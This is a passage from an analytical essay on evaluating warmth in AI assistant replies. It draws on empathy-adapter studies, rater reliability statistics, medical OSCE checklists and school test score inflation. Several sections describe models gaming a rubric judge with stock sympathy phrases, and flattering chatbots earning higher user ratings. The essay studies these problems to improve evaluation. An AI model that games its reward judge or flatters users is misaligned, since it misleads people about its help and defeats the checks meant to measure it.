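Shayegani, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *From Measurement to Expertise*, provide some evidence from longer use. They analysed 672 conversations between AI assistants and 109 people, each of whom had completed at least five. The users discussed matters ranging from distressing events to writing tasks, and rated the assistant's empathy. Their common complaints included repeated responses and solutions, generic or overly formal language, and empathy that faded after the early turns. The paper doesn't count how often each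 complaint occurred, so it can't show how many users were bothered by repetition or how soon they noticed it.

Shayegani and colleagues tried to prevent the fading with "empathetic expert adapters", small sets of extra weights added to a model that otherwise stays fixed. They trained one adapter for each of four groups of tasks. GPT-4o wrote the training replies, following prompts that described the kind of empathy each group needed. In distressing, social and personal conversations, Llama-3-8B scored 0.27 out of 1 for matching the intended pattern, compared with 0.66 when its prompt included empathy guidelines and 0.87 with the adapter. The adapters also maintained the pattern better as conversations grew longer.

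Fixing the fading could make the repetition worse. The prompt for distressing situations recommended telling users that they are not alone and that the assistant is there to help. In one example, when a user with cancer asks how a type of immunotherapy works, the adapter's answer includes "you're not alone in this journey" and promises support "every step of the way". The same model also used both phrases without the adapter when the guidelines were in its prompt. The scoring model was trained to prefer replies that followed these guidelines, and no people rated the adapters' replies. The high scores show that the adapted model learned the pattern, but users might still complain that it sounds generic.

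People won't necessarily notice flattery in a longer conversation. Someone who tires of stock phrases like "I'm so sorry for your loss" may not tire of hearing that he is right. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, participants still gave the flattering model higher ratings after eight turns. Dana Calacci, a researcher at Pennsylvania State University not involved in the study, told Scientific American that flattery tends to get worse the longer people interact with a model (*AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*).

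### How many raters a test needs

A single person's rating of a reply is noisy, even if that person is an expert. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had three experts, a larger group of online workers and three language models answer the same questions about 200 supportive conversations. The experts' median agreement with each other, measured by weighted Cohen's kappa, was 0.58. Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement with the experts was similar, at 0.60, and the online workers were less reliable than either.

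| What the experts judged | Median agreement |
|---|---|
| Practical advice | 0.77 |
| Exploring the person's experiences and feelings | 0.76 |
| Encouraging the person to say more | 0.69 |
| Showing understanding through paraphrase | 0.43 |
| Communicating an understanding of the person's experiences and feelings | 0.29 |

The experts agreed well about behaviour that is easy to see in the text, such as asking a question or giving advice. They agreed much less about whether a reply conveyed understanding, which is harder to do with a stock phrase. Kumar and colleagues attribute the low agreement partly to vague definitions, so it doesn't show that understanding is impossible to define.

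Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026) says AI models judge empathy much better than non-experts, which is true if "better" means agreeing with experts. But the non-expert workers had to answer set questions, some of which resemble rubric items. They may have applied the criteria poorly while still knowing which replies they would like to receive. The study therefore doesn't show that untrained raters are bad at recognizing warmth, though it does suggest that a test needs several of them for each reply.

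The Spearman–Brown formula estimates how much extra raters help. If $r_1$ is the reliability of one rater, meaning roughly the correlation between two such raters' scores, then the average of $k$ raters has a reliability of

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r_1}{1 + (k-1)\,r_1}$$

With a single-rater reliability of 0.3 and five raters,

$$r_5 = \frac{5 \times 0.3}{1 + 4 \times 0.3} = \frac{1.5}{2.2} \approx 0.68$$

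Ten raters would give 0.81, and a reliability of 0.9 would take 21.

The formula assumes that the raters' errors are unrelated. If most people overrate a reply that begins "I'm so sorry", adding raters will only give a more precise measure of that shared tendency.

Differences in reliability may also explain one of Shayegani and colleagues' findings. They had GPT-4 classify conversations as empathetic or not, and its classifications matched users' labels for average empathy better than their labels for separate dimensions, such as emotional or cognitive empathy. Shayegani and colleagues suggest that language models understand empathy in general but lack a detailed grasp of its parts.

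That result is not strong evidence that warmth can't be itemized, even though the judge seems to recognize the whole better than the parts. The judge's prompt asked only for an overall verdict and never mentioned the dimensions. An average of several ratings is also usually more reliable than any one of them, as the Spearman–Brown formula shows, so even a judge that rated each dimension perfectly might match the average best.

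Noisy ratings also limit how well any judge can seem to perform. Shayegani and colleagues' best prompt for GPT-4o produced scores that correlated at 0.37 with users' own. If a single user's score had a reliability of 0.3, even a perfect judge could reach a correlation of only $\sqrt{0.3}$, or about 0.55. But it is debatable how much of the variation is error. Two users may rate similar replies differently because one was comforted and the other wasn't.

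### Scores or choices

Raters can score each reply or choose between two. Scores vary with how strict each rater is, which was a weakness of Shi and colleagues' human ratings. Choosing between replies avoids this problem because the same person judges both by the same standard.

Ovsyannikova and colleagues' participants both scored replies for compassion and chose between them. Revealing the source reduced GPT-4's lead in compassion scores by 58% in the second experiment and 54% in the third. The margin by which its share of choices exceeded 50% fell by 61% and 50%, respectively. The two methods agreed closely, but participants saw both replies when scoring them, so each score was already partly a comparison. Scores from people who see only one reply might agree less well with choices.

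A choice between two replies has disadvantages too, because it can't show whether both were cold, and a rater who sees no difference still has to pick one. Participants in these experiments scored compassion but chose the reply that better addressed the person's experience, so a reply with useful advice could be chosen without being warmer. To test warmth training, it's probably best to ask raters "Which reply is warmer?" and then have them score each reply to show whether either was warm at all.

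### A rating procedure for exposing box-ticking

The best way to expose a formula would be to have people read many replies from one model before they judge it. Nobody is known to have tried the following procedure on a warmth-trained model. Groups of people first read different material. Each person then chooses the warmer of two replies to the same user, one from the trained model and one from the untrained model. Every group judges the same set of pairs.

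| What people read before choosing | What their choices measure |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The gain on first impression |
| 19 human replies to other users | The effect of tiredness |
| 19 replies from the untrained model | How quickly the untrained model's habits wear thin |
| 19 replies from the trained model | How quickly the trained model's habits wear thin |

Suppose people choose the trained model's reply 70% of the time when they have read nothing beforehand, 68% after reading the human replies and 55% after reading the trained model's own replies. Repetition has then removed most of its lead, and tiredness explains little of the loss. But anything different may seem refreshing after 19 similar replies, so another group needs to read the untrained model's replies first. If the trained model's share rises only to 75% in that group, repetition lowers the trained model's share by 15 points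 and the untrained model's by 5, which suggests that training made the replies more formulaic.

Raters should know that AI wrote both final replies, but they should not see any criteria. In some of the final pairs, the user should clearly be in the wrong. A separate group can mark which replies take the user's side. If the trained model wins only when it takes the user's side, raters are probably rewarding agreement.

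After choosing, people could do a second task, where they see one reply beside messages from five bereaved users and guess which user it was written for. With Reply A, they would do no better than the 20% expected from random guessing, but the football in Reply B would let them identify its user immediately. A model could pass this test by inserting one detail into a stock sentence, as it could to avoid the fifth criterion, but people who had already read 19 such sentences would have a good chance of noticing.

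The procedure needs 1,600 participants, because there are 80 final pairs and each pair needs five people in every group. Most participants would take about a quarter of an hour to read twenty replies. Cheng and colleagues recruited more than 1,600 people for their experiments on flattery.

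## People trained to empathy checklists and coached for tests

Medical schools have used rubrics for decades to grade students, including on empathy. In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), students move between timed stations, each with its own task. At many stations they talk to a simulated patient, someone trained to act out a case. *Empathy, Introversion and the OSCE. Reflections of a 2nd Year Medical Student* describes an examination with twelve ten-minute stations, where the school expected students to notice signs of suffering and show empathy in their replies.

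Examiners can score a station with a checklist, an overall rating or both. *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores* explains that a panel of experts agrees on what a checklist requires students to do. The examiner then marks each item. An overall rating judges the whole performance. *Are different medical school admission tests associated with the outcomes* describes an examination that used both. Its checklists gave ten points for how students communicated while taking the patient's history and ten for clinical knowledge. A separate form had four scales from 1 to 5, including one for the student's response to the patient's feelings and needs.

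The checklist resembles the four-item warmth rubric, while the scale for responding to feelings is closer to asking a judge "Is this reply warm?" According to *Evidence based checklists for objective structured clinical examinations*, doctors often disagree about which items to include in a checklist and how much weight to give them.

### Checklists and expertise

If a checklist measures skill, experienced doctors should score higher on it than students. *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) draws the conclusion in its title from research on psychiatric diagnosis in Ontario. This may be because an experienced doctor can recognize depression from a few answers and skip questions that a student would ask. She loses a point for every question she skips, just as Reply B loses points for leaving out the word "grief". An examiner who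 gives an overall rating can credit her for reaching the diagnosis sooner.

*Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* also casts doubt on checklists. Assessors used a checklist, a nine-item competency scale and an overall performance scale to score 144 people on an emergency care course. The overall scale correlated at 0.85 with the competency scale but at only 0.19 with the checklist. It also correlated more strongly with a separate knowledge test (0.27) than the checklist did (0.14, not statistically significant).

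The checklist had poor reliability, though, and noise alone can produce a low correlation. If its reliability were 0.2 and the overall scale's were 0.8, the two would correlate at only $\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.8} = 0.4$ even if they measured exactly the same skill. The 0.85 may also be too high, because both scales may reflect one general impression.

Other studies are more favorable to checklists. In *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, 45 physicians performed an ultrasound examination of the heart. Both the checklist and the overall rating distinguished between levels of expertise, but the checklist was more reliable. The paper suggests that the checklist may have done well because examiners scored each item from 1 to 5 instead of marking it done or not done. *A Comparison of Checklist and Domain-Based Ratings* found that checklist scores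 correlated with ratings of broader areas of competence, and concluded that there is no single best way to score an OSCE.

So some of the trouble with checklists may come from drafting them with all-or-nothing marks. A judge who could score "names the user's feeling" from 1 to 5 might give Reply A a 3, because "deep grief and sadness" would suit any bereaved person. But to choose between a 3 and a 5, the judge has to decide how well the reply names this man's feeling, which again requires some of the overall judgement.

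Heart ultrasound is also very different from warmth. A closer test would compare students' checklist marks for empathy with the simulated patients' own judgments of whether the students had shown any. No such comparison is known. Harada, Hirayama and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the empathy of medical students during medical interview training in Japan*, wrote that nobody had yet analysed the validity of the methods used to evaluate empathy in OSCEs. They surveyed simulated patients about what made them feel that a student had treated them with empathy.

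### Students who say the line

*Scenes, symbols and social roles* describes an observed OSCE in which the simulated patient revealed that someone in her family had died. The candidate, who was trying to gather information efficiently, paid "minimal lip-service" to the bereavement and made little eye contact. The candidate might well have received full marks on a checklist item such as "acknowledges the patient's loss".

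In *'I'm sorry to hear that'*, Laughey, Brown and Finn (2020) interviewed 19 trainee physician associates at two British medical schools about their experience of such examinations. Physician associates train for two years to do some of a doctor's work. Many of the students' complaints were about the "empathic statement", a short line like the one in the paper's title. One student said that it sounds false in an OSCE "because you have to tick the box", and that she would do more than pass a comment with a patient of her own. Another had received negative feedback in a practice examination for showing no empathy in a situation that, the student said, wouldn't have called for any in real life.

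Laughey and colleagues call the discomfort of making an empathic statement without feeling empathy "empathic dissonance". They blame teaching and assessment that rely too heavily on these statements. One widely cited consultation model recommends making at least one such statement in every patient encounter.

The students preferred to show empathy by listening, passing a tissue or getting down to the height of someone in bed. A school could add these to its checklist, but a student who needs the mark can pass a tissue as mechanically as she can say she is sorry. Laughey and colleagues question whether OSCEs should assess empathy at all, and suggest that schools which keep doing so limit it to a few stations, such as breaking bad news.

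The interviews are better evidence that students tick boxes than that patients mind. The students believed that patients could tell, and Laughey and colleagues cite earlier interviews in which simulated patients found insincere statements easy to detect. But in one of their own anecdotes, a professional responded so well to a patient in tears over a cat that the watching student thought the professional understood. He laughed once the patient had left, and the student decided that the empathy had been false. Nothing in the anecdote suggests that the patient noticed.

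There are other reasons for caution. Only nineteen people were interviewed. The two interviewers asked specifically about empathic statements and introduced the distinction between empathy from the head and from the heart themselves. They acknowledged that their own idea of empathy centred on emotional resonance, which probably influenced the analysis.

Students can also use learned phrases outside the examination. In *Being kind in unkind spaces*, a first-year medical student called Blake recalls telling a good friend "I'm really sorry about how that happened" because a delivery app didn't have the breakfast sandwich the friend wanted. Blake was startled to hear himself use what he called a "doctor voice" about something so trivial. His response would count as a success on a transfer test that counted expressions of sympathy, even though it didn't fit the situation.

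### Audit tests in schools

Education researchers have a better-developed way to check whether a trained-for score means anything. When a state rewards or punishes schools based on its own test, scores often rise quickly. Researchers then compare those gains with gains on an audit test, a second test of the same subject that nobody has a reason to prepare for. If scores rise more on the state test, they call it score inflation. *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* found considerable inflation in several states with quite different testing systems.

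This is the same design as a transfer test. The state test corresponds to the training rubric and its judge, the audit test to a judge that played no part in training, and earlier pupils to the untrained model. The main difference is that researchers can't keep a copy of the pupils as they would have been without the state test.

In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) examined the so-called "Texas miracle". Pupils had to pass the state test to graduate from high school, and the scores affected teachers' and principals' evaluations and sometimes their pay. Teachers gave the test to their own pupils. The state released the questions each year and replaced them with similar ones. To check the scores, the researchers used the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests a national sample of pupils and has no consequences for them or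 their teachers.

They divided each gain by the standard deviation of the scores, which puts both tests on a common scale. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on the state test rose by between 0.31 and 0.49 standard deviations, depending on the ethnic group, with white pupils gaining least. On NAEP, white pupils gained 0.13 and pupils of colour 0.15. The transfer ratio, the gain on the new test divided by the gain on the trained-for one, is therefore

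$$T_{\text{white}} = \frac{0.13}{0.31} \approx 0.42$$

For the group that gained most on the state test, it is 0.15/0.49, or about 0.31.

Even these ratios may be too high, because reading scores were rising across the country. White fourth-graders in Texas gained only 0.08 more on NAEP than white fourth-graders nationally, so about 0.05 of their 0.13 gain might have happened without the Texas programme. If state test scores would also have risen by that 0.05, the programme's ratio is 0.08/0.26, or 0.31. Pupils of colour in Texas gained no more on NAEP than those elsewhere, so their adjusted ratio is zero or below.

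Klein and colleagues consider narrow preparation for the state test a plausible explanation for the gap, but they didn't establish the cause. They also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools, and found the sort of pattern Campbell and Fiske warned about. The state's mathematics scores correlated at 0.81 with the state's reading scores, but at only 0.46 with scores on another mathematics test. That test required written answers, so part of the difference may be due to its format. The schools were also not a representative sample.

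*Two Watches*, a newer working paper (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026), shows that Texas wasn't an exception. It compares state tests with NAEP between 2009 and 2024, leaving out the pandemic years and any period in which a state changed its test. The table gives the average two-year gain in standard deviations and the resulting transfer ratio.

| Subject and grade | State tests | NAEP | Transfer ratio |
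|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, grade 4 | 0.075 | 0.034 | 0.45 |
| Mathematics, grade 8 | 0.054 | 0.010 | 0.19 |
| Reading, grade 4 | 0.053 | 0.007 | 0.13 |
| Reading, grade 8 | 0.056 | 0.007 | 0.13 |

In every row, state test scores rose by 0.04 to 0.05 more than NAEP scores. But the ratio is unstable from one period to the next. From 2011 to 2013, the average gains were almost the same (0.043 and 0.045), so the transfer looks complete. From 2017 to 2019, state scores rose by 0.038 while NAEP scores fell by 0.018, a ratio of −0.47. State testing may have had nothing to do with the fall. Anything that affects pupils' learning changes the NAEP score, and there is no untested group to compare them with, so these ratios are much less informative than the same figures would be for a trained and an untrained model.

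reardon and colleagues also point out that the gap is what one would expect if the state tests simply matched local teaching better. Real learning transfers incompletely between two tests that cover somewhat different things. For this reason, Koretz and Hamilton (2003), in *Teachers’ Responses to High-Stakes Testing and the Validity of Gains*, consider a plain comparison of trends useful only when the disparity is very large. They recommend finding out which specific aspects of performance improved and comparing these with what people infer from the score. Mahmoud and colleagues did something similar when they found that safety disclaimers had improved far more than specific medical statements.

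### Inflation without a value word

Daniel Koretz, who has long studied score inflation, explained in Education Week (2008) how it can happen even if every question on a test is good. A test samples a subject as a poll samples voters. When the stakes are high, teachers have a reason to concentrate on the sampled material and neglect the rest.

Suppose that a mathematics course has ten equally important topics and the test regularly covers four of them. Pupils start with half marks on every topic. After a year of coaching, they get 80% on the four tested topics and 45% on the other six. Their test score has risen by 30 points, but their average across the whole course is

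$$\frac{4 \times 80 + 6 \times 45}{10} = 59$$

The gain is 9 points. An audit test that drew on all ten topics would give a transfer ratio of 0.3, even though the examiners marked every answer correctly and no pupil cheated.

Koretz (2005) argues in *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores* that matching a test to the curriculum isn't enough to prevent score inflation. In Education Week he cites Kentucky, whose test was based on the state's own standards but still showed some of the most serious inflation in the research literature. Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996) surveyed teachers there for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*. The teachers seem to have suspected inflation, since they credited the first gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to improved knowledge or skills.

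In reardon and colleagues' data, state scores outpaced NAEP scores by nearly as much in mathematics as in reading, even though the topics of fourth-grade mathematics can be listed and "can add fractions" isn't an evaluative description. Thick concepts therefore aren't needed to explain a collapse in rated warmth. It could happen, as in mathematics, because the list covers only part of what matters and the training neglects the rest.

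However, the comparison doesn't show that this is the reason. An examiner can audit a mathematics course by drawing new questions from an agreed syllabus, but warmth has no such syllabus. If warmth can't be fully itemized, a rubric isn't a sample from a longer list of criteria, and drawing new criteria each year or at each training step would still miss the part that criteria can't capture. An audit would have to rely on people's overall judgements.

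### Medical students and models

Students could over-optimize for an empathy checklist even though they get far fewer scored attempts than a model. A student may face a dozen exam stations in a year, while a model that writes eight replies to each of 3,000 prompts receives 24,000 scores in one pass through the data. But students usually know roughly what the examiner is looking for. After hearing once that "I'm sorry to hear that" earns a mark, they can decide to say it, whereas a model that never sees the rubric has to find the phrase by trial and error.

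Students also know when they are being examined. The student who ticked the box in her OSCE expected to behave differently with her own patients, and she may have been right. Rubric training changes the model that users later talk to, so a habit it learns for the judge will also appear in ordinary conversations unless something in the prompt prevents it. Blake's "doctor voice" suggests that people can carry over trained habits too, but he noticed the phrase and resolved to keep his two ways of talking separate.

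Empathic dissonance, one of the students' complaints, has no clear equivalent in a model. It is a conflict between what a person says and what she feels, and it could occur even if her words were perfect for the patient. Any fault in Reply A is in the text, so a rater can judge it without deciding whether the model feels anything. The students' other complaint, that the checklist required sympathy at moments that didn't call for it, applies to models much more directly, because the fixed weights in the warmth rubric can encourage the same mistake.

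The students knew how to be warm before anyone gave them a checklist. Many could describe what they would rather do for a patient, yet some still produced the stock line when a mark depended on it. So a formulaic reply isn't good evidence that its writer doesn't understand warmth. A model that writes Reply A after rubric training may have learned a great deal about consolation from human writing and then, in effect, been rewarded for not using it.
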